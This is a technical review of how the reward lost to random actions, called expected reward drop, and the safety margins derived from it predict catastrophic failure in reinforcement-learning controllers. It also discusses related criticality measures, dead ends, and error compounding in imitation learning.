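# How well the reward lost to random actions predicts catastrophic failure in autonomous controllers

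## The measure and the question it is meant to answer

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a computer program uses a numerical score to learn how to make a series of decisions. At each step, the program observes the *state* of its surroundings, takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a number that the designers chose so that good results score high and bad ones low. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on what the program observes. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, notes that control engineers call the program the controller and its surroundings the plant.

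The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come in a run of the task, or *episode*. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A much smaller γ produces a controller that favors immediate reward at the expense of later reward.

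*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition of the *Q-value* of an action in a given state: the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. If all the actions in a state have the same Q-value, the choice among them does not affect the expected return.

In a simple example, a controller can move left, stay put or move right, and there is a ledge somewhere to its left. Its policy avoids the ledge and earns a return of 10, while a fall makes the return −20, with no discounting. One step from the ledge, staying and moving right both have a Q-value of 10, and moving left has a Q-value of −20. Two steps away, all three actions have a Q-value of 10 because the policy can undo a single wrong move.

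### Why anyone wants to know which moments are dangerous

At most moments in a controller's work, the exact choice of action matters little. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia et al., 2018) describes an autonomous car on an empty highway, which can speed up a little, slow down or drift slightly without consequence. But if a vehicle ahead slams on its brakes, the car must slow down at once. A supervisor who knew when such critical moments were coming could attend to something else the rest of the time.

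In *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) had freight transport in mind, where an accident can destroy the vehicle and cargo and kill people. A fuller account, *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024), describes two users: a small team that has to divide its attention among several drones or self-driving trucks, and an analyst who has to explain a failure afterward, such as a series of detours that delayed a shipment by 20 hours. The record of such a run may hold thousands or even millions of steps, only a few of which decided the outcome.

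Constant watching is a poor substitute because it diminishes the value of automation and tires the person who does it. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* makes this point in a related setting, where people teach learning programs. A later assessment checklist, in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), includes the question of whether the system highlights critical states for the human overseer. In a worked example with several drones, the system does this with a screen that shows each drone's proposed path, the separation distances and an indicator for a drone that is stuck.

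### Earlier measures

The oldest relevant measure is the highest Q-value in a state minus the lowest. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used it to decide when a trained program should advise a learner, given a fixed number of pieces of advice. They credit the formula to Clouse, who had used it to gauge a learner's confidence. The gap is 30 one step from the ledge and 0 two steps from it.

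Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a similar gap to decide when to attack a game-playing program. Slightly altering the images the program receives can make it choose badly, but frequent attacks are easier to detect. Lin and colleagues therefore attacked only when the program's highest-rated action scored far above its lowest-rated one. In the table-tennis game Pong, an alteration made the program lose the point when the ball was close to the paddle but had no effect when the ball was far away. Across five Atari games, the selective attack reduced the score as much as attacking at every step, with about a quarter as many interventions.

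Huang and colleagues defined critical states as those in which acting randomly produces a much worse result than acting optimally, and measured this as the highest Q-value minus the mean. One step from the ledge, the highest Q-value is 10 and the mean is 0, so the difference is 10. The researchers wanted to help people judge when to trust a robot, and they used people's own opinions as the standard of correctness. In one study, participants who were shown six positions from Pong agreed that two were critical.

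Spielberg and Azaria (2018), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, tied a state's criticality to the variance of the Q-values across actions. A human trainer could supply the criticality without naming the right action, much as a driving instructor tells a student to watch out. They wanted to speed up learning, not to find accidents. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) also used variance, treated every action in the state being examined as equally likely, and set its threshold so that a tenth of all states counted as critical.

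A measure that gives every action equal weight can rate an uneventful stretch of road as critical. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a driver who suddenly turns the wheel and hits a wall, which is nearly always possible and nearly always terrible. The paper proposes weighting each action by the probability that the policy takes it, which brings the measure closer to human judgement and makes it depend on the policy. The objection to equal weights applies just as much to the quantity that Grushin and colleagues later defined, because they also used uniformly random actions.

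They criticized the evidence for the earlier measures. Researchers usually tested a measure by disturbing the controller's actions at the moments with the highest values and checking that the score fell. This test exposes false alarms, but it tends to miss moments with low values at which a mistake would do serious harm, because nobody disturbs the controller then. The values were also hard to interpret. An operator cannot tell from a difference of 0.6 between two action probabilities how much cargo is at stake.

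### The expected reward drop

What Grushin and colleagues added in 2023 was a ground truth, a value that anyone with a suitable simulator can measure and against which any quicker indicator can be checked. They called it true criticality; *expected reward drop* describes it more plainly. For a disturbance that begins at step t and lasts n steps,

c(t, n) = E[return under the policy] − E[return when actions t to t + n − 1 are uniformly random]

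where E stands for the expected, or average, value. The policy takes over again after the last random action. The random draw includes the action that the policy would have chosen anyway, so n random actions amount to somewhat fewer than n mistakes. The result comes in units of reward, which ties it to whatever the application already counts.

At the ledge, a fall lowers the reward from 10 to −20, so the expected drop in reward is 30 times the probability of a fall. One step from the edge, a single random action causes a fall one time in three, so the expected drop is 10. Two steps away, one random action cannot cause a fall, so the expected drop is 0. Two random actions cause a fall only if both go left, which happens one time in nine, so the expected drop is 3.33. With three random actions, 5 of the 27 possible sequences cause a fall, so the expected drop is 5.56.

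| Steps from the ledge | Highest minus lowest Q-value | Drop, 1 random action | Drop, 2 random actions | Drop, 3 random actions | Safety margin at a tolerance of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 13.33 | 15.56 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 5.56 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 6 |

Grushin and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper why they passed over several other definitions. Variance measures spread and can rank situations in the wrong order. Suppose the policy's action earns 100 and each of 20 alternatives earns −100. Ignoring the policy loses 200, and the variance is about 1,814. If the rewards of the 21 actions are instead spread evenly from −100 to 100, replacing the best action with a random one loses only 100 on average, yet the variance rises to about 3,667.

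Using the worst action instead of a random one has a different defect, because the simulator would have to rely on the policy's own ranking to identify the worst action. A faulty policy may rank its actions wrongly, so that the action it ranks worst does little damage and the measure misses the danger.

They also considered measuring the loss from the best possible policy instead of the controller's own. That would make the measure independent of the controller's faults, but finding the best policy may be intractable. Because they used the controller's own policy, a controller that walks straight off the ledge has an expected reward drop of zero, since it falls with or without the random actions.

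Computing the drop exactly is rarely feasible. With three actions and 32 random steps there are already about 1.9 quadrillion sequences. The 2024 paper therefore estimates it by sampling:

1. Run the controller to step t and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the policy continue, and add up the discounted rewards.
3. Return to the saved state, take n random actions, hand control back to the policy and add up the rewards again. Repeat with fresh random actions.
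4. Subtract the average of the disturbed runs from the undisturbed one.

The repetitions stop once the estimate is 95% likely to lie within a chosen error (0.2 units of reward in the experiments) of the true value. At γ = 0.99, each run can also stop after 459 steps, because later rewards are discounted to less than 1% of their original value. If the environment behaves randomly, the second step needs repeating too.

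### Proxy criticality and the safety margin

A truck on the road cannot return to an earlier state and try different actions, so its controller needs a *proxy criticality*, a number it can compute on the spot from present and past observations. For this, Grushin and colleagues adapted the measure of Lin and colleagues. They used the highest Q-value minus the lowest or, for policies that output probabilities, the largest log probability minus the smallest. The proxy must rise and fall at least roughly with the expected reward drop, but it does not have to equal it. How closely the two move together can be measured in the simulator.

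To use the two quantities, an operator sets a tolerance ζ (zeta), the largest acceptable average loss of reward. The *safety margin* is the largest n for which c(t, n′) ≤ ζ for every n′ from 0 to n. The condition must hold for every n′ because a longer disturbance sometimes does less damage than a shorter one, and the margin should stop before the first breach. With a tolerance of 5, the margin is 0 at one step from the ledge and 2 at two steps.

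To estimate margins in real time, Grushin and colleagues collect pairs of proxy and drop values from many simulated episodes, sampling both low and high proxy values. For each proxy level and each n, they record the 95th percentile of the measured drops in a lookup table. The deployed controller computes its proxy, uses the table to estimate the margin, and calls for a person when the margin is small. In Atari trials, margins were generally smaller just before the controlled ship was destroyed than over the whole game.

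The ledge example shows how much the margins depend on the choice of proxy. The gap between Q-values is 0 both two and three steps away from the ledge, but the true margins are 2 and 6. A lookup table based on the gap has to give both positions the same margin. If the controller spends more than 5% of its zero-gap time two steps away, the 95% figure sets that margin at 2, which is cautious and produces some false alarms. If it spends less than 5% there and the rest three steps away, the margin is 6, even though six random actions from two steps away lose about 10 in reward on average, double the tolerance. So the table can miss a danger that is rare among moments with the same proxy value.

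The 95% is the share of comparable situations in which the *average* loss stays within the tolerance, so it does not describe the outcome of any single run. For example, the margin of 2 at two steps from the ledge is correct by the definition, even though one in nine pairs of random actions ends in a fall that loses six times as much reward as the tolerance allows.

### Catastrophe, reward and harm

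The formula has no term for catastrophe. A catastrophe is an outcome such as a death or an irreversible major loss, regardless of the reward assigned to it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines catastrophic mistakes as irreparable ones. In its model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. A single zero payoff makes the whole product zero, whereas a return is a sum, so enough small gains can offset one large loss.

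A catastrophe may have no effect on reward. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, since researchers do not mind if a program dies millions of times while it learns, so *Trial without Error* (2017) stipulated some for its experiments. In Pong, the catastrophe was the paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. The expected reward drop is computed from Pong's score, so there is no reason to expect it to rise as the paddle approaches that area.

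Whether a large loss of reward predicts catastrophe depends partly on how closely a controller's real errors resemble a few random actions, and on whether the damage follows soon enough for the calculation to register it. Whether lost reward measures harm is a separate question, as the ledge example shows. If the designers had scored a fall at 5 instead of −20, no disturbance could reduce the reward by more than 5, so no number of random actions would breach the tolerance. The safety margin would be unlimited, even though the ledge and the drop to the ground were the same. It remains to decide what else should count, such as who is standing below, whether anyone can repair the damage, and how the loss would rank on the severity scales that safety engineers draw up without a reward function.

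## What the definition implies about catastrophe

Under the definition, a small expected reward drop sometimes implies that a catastrophe is unlikely, but the drop can also be zero when a catastrophe is certain. Grushin and colleagues estimated the drop by simulation and did not derive formulas for it. Except where a source is named, the formulas and numerical examples below are this report's own, derived from their definition.

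### One random action, then several

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from following the policy from there. If m actions are available, the expected reward drop for one random action is

c(t, 1) = V(s) − [Q(s, a₁) + … + Q(s, aₘ)] / m

which is the value of the state minus the mean Q-value. One step from the ledge, this is 10 − 0 = 10. If the policy always picks the action with the highest Q-value, the result equals the measure that Huang and colleagues used. The two differ when the policy picks a worse action.

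For longer disturbances, compare a controller that takes n − 1 random actions with one that takes n. They behave identically until the last random action, so the difference between their returns is the one-step drop in whatever state they have reached by then. Each further random action therefore adds one term:

c(t, n) = E[c₁(s₀)] + γE[c₁(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹E[c₁(sₙ₋₁)]

Here c₁(s) is the one-step drop in state s, and sₖ is the state after k random actions. For example, when the controller is two steps from the ledge, the first random action causes no drop in reward. It has a one-in-three chance of leaving the controller one step from the ledge, where the one-step drop is 10, so the second random action adds 3.33.

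This identity is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state. According to the lemma, the difference in expected return between a new policy and an old one is the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages, averaged over the states and actions that the new policy produces. Sun (2021) writes this out step by step in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*. Here the new policy is the controller with n random actions inserted. The sum stops after n terms because the controller's own actions have an average advantage of zero.

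The identity implies that a hazard contributes to the expected reward drop only to the extent that random actions reach it. To explain why random exploration may never find a distant goal, Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states in which one of the three actions leads forward and the other two lead back toward the start. In a chain of length 50, a program that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the far end. If the goal were replaced by a cliff, the expected reward drop at the start would be practically zero for any n an operator might choose. Yet a controller with a fault that always sent it forward would go over the cliff in about 50 steps.

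### How the size of the penalty limits the risk

Suppose that the reward consists of ordinary reward, such as points or deliveries, and a single penalty C if a catastrophe happens. Without discounting,

drop = loss of ordinary reward + C × added probability of catastrophe

The added probability is the probability of catastrophe with n random actions minus the probability under the policy alone. If random actions do not raise ordinary reward, the first term cannot be negative, and so

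added probability of catastrophe ≤ drop / C

If the penalty for catastrophe is 1,000, a drop of 1 in reward means that the random actions add at most 0.1 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, whereas with a penalty of 1 the same drop allows an increase of up to 100 percentage points.

The actual added probability of catastrophe may be well below the bound. At the ledge, a fall brings a penalty of 20 and forfeits the ordinary reward of 10. One step away, the drop of 10 limits the added probability of a fall to 50%, but the actual figure is 33%, because a third of the drop is lost ordinary reward. For the same reason, a large drop need not involve any danger. A drop of 50 on a delivery route may come entirely from late parcels.

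The bound also leaves out the risk of catastrophe under the controller's own policy. If a truck has a 5% chance of crashing without random actions and a 5.1% chance with them, only the increase of 0.1 percentage points enters the calculation.

The condition about ordinary reward is easy to break, especially for cautious controllers. Suppose a truck slows down outside a school, where a collision carries a penalty of 1,000. Random actions would make it go faster, which would gain 4 in ordinary reward through earlier delivery but raise the chance of a collision by 0.5 percentage points, an expected penalty of 5. Slowing down is the better choice, but the drop is only 5 − 4 = 1, so the bound gives 0.1 percentage points, a fifth of the true increase. To repair the bound, an analyst has to add the largest possible gain in ordinary reward to the drop before dividing by C.

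The drop is estimated from a limited number of simulated runs, so the estimate can miss a rare catastrophe. The rule Grushin and colleagues use to stop sampling relies on the standard deviation of the results and requires only ten runs. It assumes that the results are normally distributed, but a rare catastrophe with a large penalty makes the distribution far from normal. If random actions cause a catastrophe with a penalty of 1,000 in one run out of 1,000 and otherwise change nothing, the true drop is 1. Ten runs will include no catastrophe 99% of the time, in which case the results are identical, their standard deviation is zero, and the procedure stops with an estimate of zero.

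Even the permitted error of 0.2 is too large for some purposes. If the penalty for a catastrophe is 1,000, an operator who wants to limit the added probability of one to one in a million needs a tolerance of 0.001.

### Delay

Discounting weakens the bound further because a penalty that arrives after K steps counts for only γᴷ of its size. If a policy avoids catastrophe without random actions, and the same condition holds for discounted ordinary reward, then the probability that random actions lead to a catastrophe within K steps is at most the drop divided by γᴷC. The table gives this bound for a drop of 1, a penalty of 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.99.

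| Steps until the catastrophe | Weight of the penalty | Penalty after discounting | Upper limit on its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 366 | 0.27% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 49 | 2% |
| 459 | 0.99% | 9.9 | 10% |
| 688 | 0.099% | 0.99 | none |

A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 459 steps in 46 seconds. If a truck takes a wrong turn toward a bridge that is five minutes away and too low for it, the penalty for hitting the bridge is 3,000 steps away. At the moment of the turn, that penalty has less than a trillionth of its full weight.

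The simulation procedure leaves out even that remainder because it stops counting after 459 steps. Grushin and colleagues chose this cut-off so that the expected error would be 1% of the drop, but their calculation assumes that differences in reward follow the same distribution at every step. A single large penalty at the end of a run violates this assumption. They acknowledge the limitation and recommend a long enough horizon, which would include late penalties in the sum but still give them tiny weights because of discounting.

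Leaving out the discount was also considered, but rejected because the controller had learned to maximise discounted return and it seemed unfair to assess it by a different total. Discounting is a reasonable way to judge the controller's choices given its training, but it is poorly suited to judging danger because a collision does the same damage after five minutes as after five seconds.

### Dead ends

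Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, define a *dead end* as a state from which the bad outcome, here a catastrophe, has a probability of 1 whatever actions follow. They looked for such states in the hospital records of intensive-care patients.

In a dead end, random actions cannot make the catastrophe more likely. If they also leave ordinary reward unchanged and there is no discounting, the drop in reward is zero for every n, so the safety margin is unlimited. A controller that has just stepped off the ledge therefore has the same measured safety margin as one on open ground.

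The drop can also mislead an operator as a controller enters a dead end. Suppose a controller reaches a state where one of its ten actions leads to a dead end and the other nine are harmless. With a penalty of 1,000, the drop for one random action is 100. If the controller then takes the fatal action, the drop falls to zero, just as it would if the controller had moved away from the danger. Fatemi and colleagues point out that the states next to dead ends may be the most important to flag because they may offer the last chance to avoid failure. An alarm based on the drop can work in those states, but only if someone acts on it before the next step.

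With discounting, the drop in a dead end can be nonzero. In Life-Gate, a small grid world that Fatemi and colleagues built as a test, a controller that has entered a dead end may wander for a random number of steps before it reaches the "death gate". Discounting shrinks the penalty more the later death comes. Suppose the policy would reach a gate in 10 steps and random actions would take 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 shrinks to 904 under the policy and to 605 under random actions, so the drop is −299 even though death is certain in both cases.

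Fatemi and colleagues detect dead ends by the level of the Q-values instead of the differences between them. They give a reward of −1 for the bad outcome and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The Q-value of an action under the best possible policy is then minus the lowest achievable probability of the bad outcome after that action. A state is a dead end exactly when every action has a Q-value of −1. Q-values near −1 also identify states that are nearly hopeless. If every action leaves a 90% chance of death, all the Q-values are −0.9, which indicates the danger even though the expected reward drop under the best possible policy is zero.

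A discounted version of this approach needs a limit on how long a dead end can last. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) assumes that failure follows within H steps of entering one. A failure cost of 1 then has a discounted value of at least γᴴ⁻¹ on entry. The best policy incurs no cost from a safe state, so a threshold can separate safe states from dead ends. The paper criticises an earlier method for calculating the cost under the controller's own task policy, because that method could mistake a safe state for a dead end when the controller had not yet explored it enough to find the way out.

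### When the policy itself is mistaken

The drop is measured from the controller's own performance, so a controller that performs badly has less reward to lose. Spielberg and Azaria make a similar point in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, where they note that a chance to shoot for three points in basketball seems less critical for a novice, who will probably miss, than for a professional.

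Where a crash is possible, the reward lost to random actions can direct attention to the wrong controller. Suppose a few random inputs raise a good driver's chance of crashing on ice from 1% to 41%, and a poor driver's from 50% to 60%. With a penalty of 1,000 for a crash, the expected reward drops by 400 for the good driver and 100 for the poor one. A supervisor who relies on this drop will watch the good driver, although the poor driver is more likely to crash.

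The drop can even be negative. For example, a ledge controller might move right everywhere except one step from the ledge, where a fault makes it move left. Its return from there is −20. A random move left makes it fall at once, and staying put makes it fall on the next step, when the policy takes over again. Moving right saves it and earns 10. The mean Q-value is −10, so the drop for one random action is −20 − (−10) = −10. A longer disturbance cannot lower the return either, because it is already at its minimum, so the safety margin is unlimited.

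A negative drop, sampling error aside, proves that the controller's policy is not optimal. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) gives a form of the performance difference lemma that compares a policy with the best possible one. Measured this way, the loss from any single action is never negative, so no disturbance can improve on the best policy on average.

The identity for n steps gives a similar test. If the drop shrinks as n grows, random actions must be reaching states where they do better than the policy. This could explain why, in one of Grushin and colleagues' two Pong programs, the 95th percentile of the drop was almost always lower after 32 random actions than after 16. They found that the disturbance left the program temporarily "confused", so that it sometimes lost a second point after the random actions had ended. In some cases, this was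 more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

Grushin and colleagues acknowledge the problem of mistaken policies. When a controller's ship is destroyed in the Atari game Beamrider, the controller's own actions have usually led to the loss, so the drop in reward from random actions is small at the moment an operator most needs a warning. They use random actions instead of the ones the policy ranks worst, so the disturbance doesn't depend on a faulty ranking, but the undisturbed run still follows the faulty policy.

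They reply that the proxy may be high even when the drop is low. A controller learns its Q-values or action probabilities from many situations, and it makes a fatal choice because that choice worked in situations that looked similar. If the choice of action mattered a great deal in those situations, the proxy will usually be high in this one too. The operator will then get a warning, which is useful even though the definition counts it as a false alarm.

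The reply is plausible for a lapse in a familiar situation. A controller that has learned to avoid ledges, but misjudges its position by one step, may still assign a very low value to moving left. The reply is much less plausible for a danger the controller has never learned. A controller that has never fallen may rate all three moves at about 10, so the gap between its Q-values is close to zero and the proxy is as low as the drop. The reply also depends on the lookup table, which can miss a high drop that is rare at its proxy level. If the policy was mistaken in nearly all the recorded moments at that level, the table would record a small drop there. It would then show a wide margin unless a lower proxy level had already produced a high drop.

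Grushin and colleagues tested their reply in Beamrider, but their plans for future work still include a search for another definition that would avoid the "confusing situation" of a high proxy value and a small drop in reward.

### Equal averages and unequal risks

Even when the policy is sound, the drop is an average, so different risks can produce the same drop. Suppose a state has ten actions and the policy's own choice loses no reward. If each of the other nine loses 10, the drop for one random action is 9. It is also 9 if eight of the nine lose nothing and the last loses 90. If a loss of 10 means a dented bumper and a loss of 90 means a wrecked truck, the two situations call for different precautions, but they have the same value in the lookup table.

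A Q-value also averages over the possible outcomes of a single action, which can hide a rare, large loss. Suppose that one action always earns 0, while another earns 1 with a probability of 99.9% and loses 999 otherwise. Both have a Q-value of 0, so choosing between them at random produces no drop in expected reward. *Drowning in Routine* (2026), a paper on training agents over many turns, calls a state routine only if every action the policy might take has the same distribution of returns, so this state would not qualify. Measures of tail risk, which focus on the worst few percent of outcomes, address the same weakness.

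A driver on an empty road could swerve into a wall, but Spielberg and Azaria observe that the variance of the Q-values may be low there because most actions, such as a small change in speed, have no notable effect. Harmless actions dilute the mean drop in the same way. If one of 100 possible commands hits the wall and loses 1,000 in reward, while the others lose nothing, the drop is 10. If finer controls raise the number of commands to 1,000 and still only one hits the wall, the drop is 1. At the ledge, adding a fourth action that sounds a horn and leaves the controller where it is reduces the drop at one step from 10 to 7.5. Both changes reduce the drop without changing the hazard.

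Variance would distinguish the two cases with ten actions, because it is 9 when nine actions lose 10 and 729 when one action loses 90. But variance can rank a situation with a smaller average loss as more critical, as in the 21-action example of Grushin and colleagues. The loss of 200 in that example is the loss from taking one of the 20 bad actions. Their definition includes the policy's action in the random draw, so the average loss is 20/21 of 200, or 190.5. That is still well above the 100 in the other situation, so their argument holds.

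Variance has an advantage over the drop when the policy is mistaken. For the ledge controller with a single fault, the three Q-values are −20, −20 and 10. Their variance is 200, which shows that the choice matters, whereas the drop is −10. Neither measure helps with a controller that walks left everywhere, because all its Q-values near the ledge are −20.

Weighting by the policy's own probabilities, as Spielberg and Azaria suggested, makes rare disasters harder to find. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of this kind to train language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. It defines the criticality of a state as the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent resamples its next action from its own policy. Across 294 states from 70 tasks, resampling made almost no difference to the reward in more than half, and the standard deviation exceeded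 0.4 in about 10%.

If every answer scores either 0 or 1, a standard deviation above 0.4 means that the agent's actions fail between 20% and 80% of the time. An agent that takes a ruinous action once in 1,000 draws has a standard deviation of only 0.03. That low value is acceptable in a training method, because training gains most from decisions that could easily go either way. Shen and colleagues use the entropy of the policy as a faster indicator. Entropy is high when the agent spreads its probability over many actions, so it is low for a confident agent even when that agent is wrong.

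### The scale of reward

The drop is measured in units of reward, so it depends on choices that don't affect the controller's best behaviour. If the designers multiply all rewards by 100, the best policy stays the same but every drop becomes 100 times larger. Moments ranked by their drop stay in the same order, so an operator can compensate by raising the tolerance from 5 to 500.

Changing the penalty alone is harder to correct for. At the ledge, the best policy is to stay away from the edge as long as a fall gives a return below 10. One step from the edge, the drop for one random action is a third of the difference between 10 and that return. That drop is 0.33 if the designers score a fall at 9, 10 at −20, and 100 at −290.

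Suppose also that, at some point past the ledge, a random action has an even chance of losing a parcel worth 8, so the drop there is 4. A supervisor who can attend to only one of the two moments will watch the parcel if a fall scores 9 and the ledge if it scores −20. Under both reward functions, the best policy is to stay off the ledge and keep the parcel, so observing a controller that does both gives no indication of how heavily its reward function penalises a fall. Turning a drop into a limit on the probability of catastrophe therefore requires finding the penalty in the reward function itself.

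## When small errors die out and when they grow

The reward lost to a run of random actions is, by the n-step identity, a sum of one-step losses, and the size of each loss depends on whether the controller can recover afterward. Much of the theory of recovery comes from *imitation learning*, where a program learns a policy by copying the recorded actions of an expert, such as a human driver.

### Compounding error and recoverability

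Even a controller that imitates an expert well makes occasional mistakes. One mistake can put it in a situation the expert never encountered, where it has no example to copy and is likely to make more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that because of this *compounding error* the loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task lasts T steps, the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and the imitator departs from the expert's choice with probability ε per step in the situations the expert encounters. The imitator's expected total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most Tε, and a mistake can add a loss of up to 1 on every remaining step.

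*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a second bound, uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward.

With T = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the first bound is 1,000 and the second is 5. The loss over 1,000 steps cannot exceed 1,000 anyway, so the first bound adds no information. The true loss can also be large. If the first mistake leads to a dead end that adds a loss of 1 on every step from then on, the expected loss is about 368. Ross and colleagues cite another example, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. It errs once in 1,000 predictions when given the correct previous item, but about 284 times in 1,000 when given its own previous output, according to the formula they quote.

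The figures of 1,000 and 5 aren't directly comparable, because ε has a different meaning in each bound. In the second, it is the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself gets into. A driving program might make one mistake in 1,000 steps on the road but one in two on the grass. An error rate of 0.001 on the expert's recordings therefore doesn't justify the figure of 5, even if the expert could recover from any mistake with a loss of 5. Ross and colleagues designed the training method DAgger to close this gap. The imitator drives, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action, and the imitator trains again on all the examples so far, which now include recoveries.

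If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays roughly constant however long the task is. If one action can lead to a dead end, u can be as large as T, and the second bound becomes T²ε, the same as the first.

The expected reward drop is an average over random actions, while u is the worst-case drop for a single action. One step from the ledge, a random action loses 10 on average and 30 at worst. If the policy's own action is the best of m available actions, the worst loss is at most m times the average. The average is therefore a fair guide to u when there are three actions, but with 1,000 actions the worst loss can be 1,000 times the average, and with a continuous range of steering angles the average sets no limit on it. The bound also applies only if u holds in every situation the imitator reaches, so a small drop at one moment is not enough.

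The expected reward drop does have one advantage over u. It is calculated with the controller under test back in control after the random actions, whereas u is calculated as if an expert takes over, and a program that drives alone has no expert to get it off the grass.

### Exponential growth in continuous control

The bounds above count any departure from the expert's action as a mistake. That works when the controller chooses among a few moves, but a learned steering angle almost never exactly matches the expert's, so ε is practically 1. In continuous control, the outcome depends on how large the departures are and whether they shrink.

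*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems in which small errors should shrink. In an exponentially stable system, the effect of a disturbance fades by at least a fixed factor per step, up to a constant multiplier. Ignoring that multiplier, a factor of 0.9 reduces a deviation of 1 to 0.35 after ten steps. Simchowitz and colleagues assumed this kind of stability both when the controller does nothing and when the expert controls the system. The expert and the system are smooth and contain no randomness. The imitator learns from demonstrations alone, without knowing how the system responds to its actions. Its policy is also smooth and reacts only to the current state, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state.

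Even under these mild conditions, there are families of tasks in which every such imitator can fail badly on at least one task despite a small training error. On that task, the error in operation is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 131 after 100 steps and 17,300 after 200.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections for sideways errors. In the relevant part of each system, the expert stays on a line, so the demonstrations contain no such corrections. For one choice of the constants, each step multiplies a sideways error by |1.2 + a| in the first system and by |a − 0.95| in the second, where a is the strength of the imitator's sideways correction. The experts use −1.2 and 0.95 respectively, which remove the error in one step.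 Either value multiplies the error by 2.15 per step if used in the other system. The best single value for both systems, a = −0.125, multiplies the error by 1.075 per step in each, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 96 steps.

Both systems would have been stable if the imitator had done nothing, so the instability comes from its own reactions. In one of them, an interaction between sideways motion and motion along the line keeps sideways errors from growing, but copying the expert's actions cancels that interaction.

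In simulations of a system built this way, Simchowitz and colleagues found that random actions outperformed every learned policy. The random actions caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate. During training, a standard imitator's error on held-out demonstrations, the usual measure of progress, fell while its error in operation rose.

Replacing this imitator's actions with random ones for a whole run would improve performance, so the drop in reward would be negative. A short burst of random actions can have the opposite effect, because it pushes the system sideways and the imitator then takes over again and amplifies the error. The drop will be large if the imitator would otherwise have stayed near the line for the rest of the simulation, and small or negative if it was already far off.

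Some changes to the policy avoid the exponential growth in these examples. With *action chunking*, the imitator chooses a sequence of actions, four or eight in the experiments, and carries it out without reacting to the state. During the sequence, the system's natural stability can reduce the error. A *diffusion policy*, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, also outperformed the standard imitator, and adding action chunking improved it further.

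Random corrections can remove the error in most runs but make it much larger in the rest. In a simplified one-dimensional system, each step multiplies the error by 1.05, and the imitator does not know in which direction to correct it. If it chooses by coin toss at every step, the right correction removes the error for good and the wrong one multiplies it by 2.1. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 still has an error, but that error is 1,668 times its original size. The average error has grown by a factor of just 1.6. An estimate based on a few dozen runs would probably miss the failure.

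Better data can limit the error without any change to the type of policy. If the expert's demonstrations cover the surrounding states densely enough, for instance because someone added noise to the expert's actions, the bound on the error grows in proportion to H. This holds even for systems that are unstable without control, as long as the expert stabilizes them. Without such coverage, every method that learns from demonstrations alone can fail on some unstable systems. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the error can then grow by a factor of 2ᴴ, again up to a ceiling. After ten steps, that factor is 1,024. Their proof requires the system to have enough dimensions for the length of the task.

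These theorems concern the worst task in a family the researchers constructed, so they do not show how often ordinary controllers amplify their errors.

### Lyapunov exponents of trained controllers

The standard measure of whether small errors grow is the largest *Lyapunov exponent*, λ. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance apart, each step multiplies the gap by e^λ on average. The copies converge if λ is negative and separate if it is positive.

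Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the exponent for neural-network controllers in seven simulated tasks. They trained three controllers per task with each of three learning methods, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. They then displaced the starting state by 0.0001 and tracked the gap between the original and displaced runs for 1,000 steps, regularly rescaling it to keep it small. With a controller that took no action, the exponent was 0 in every task.

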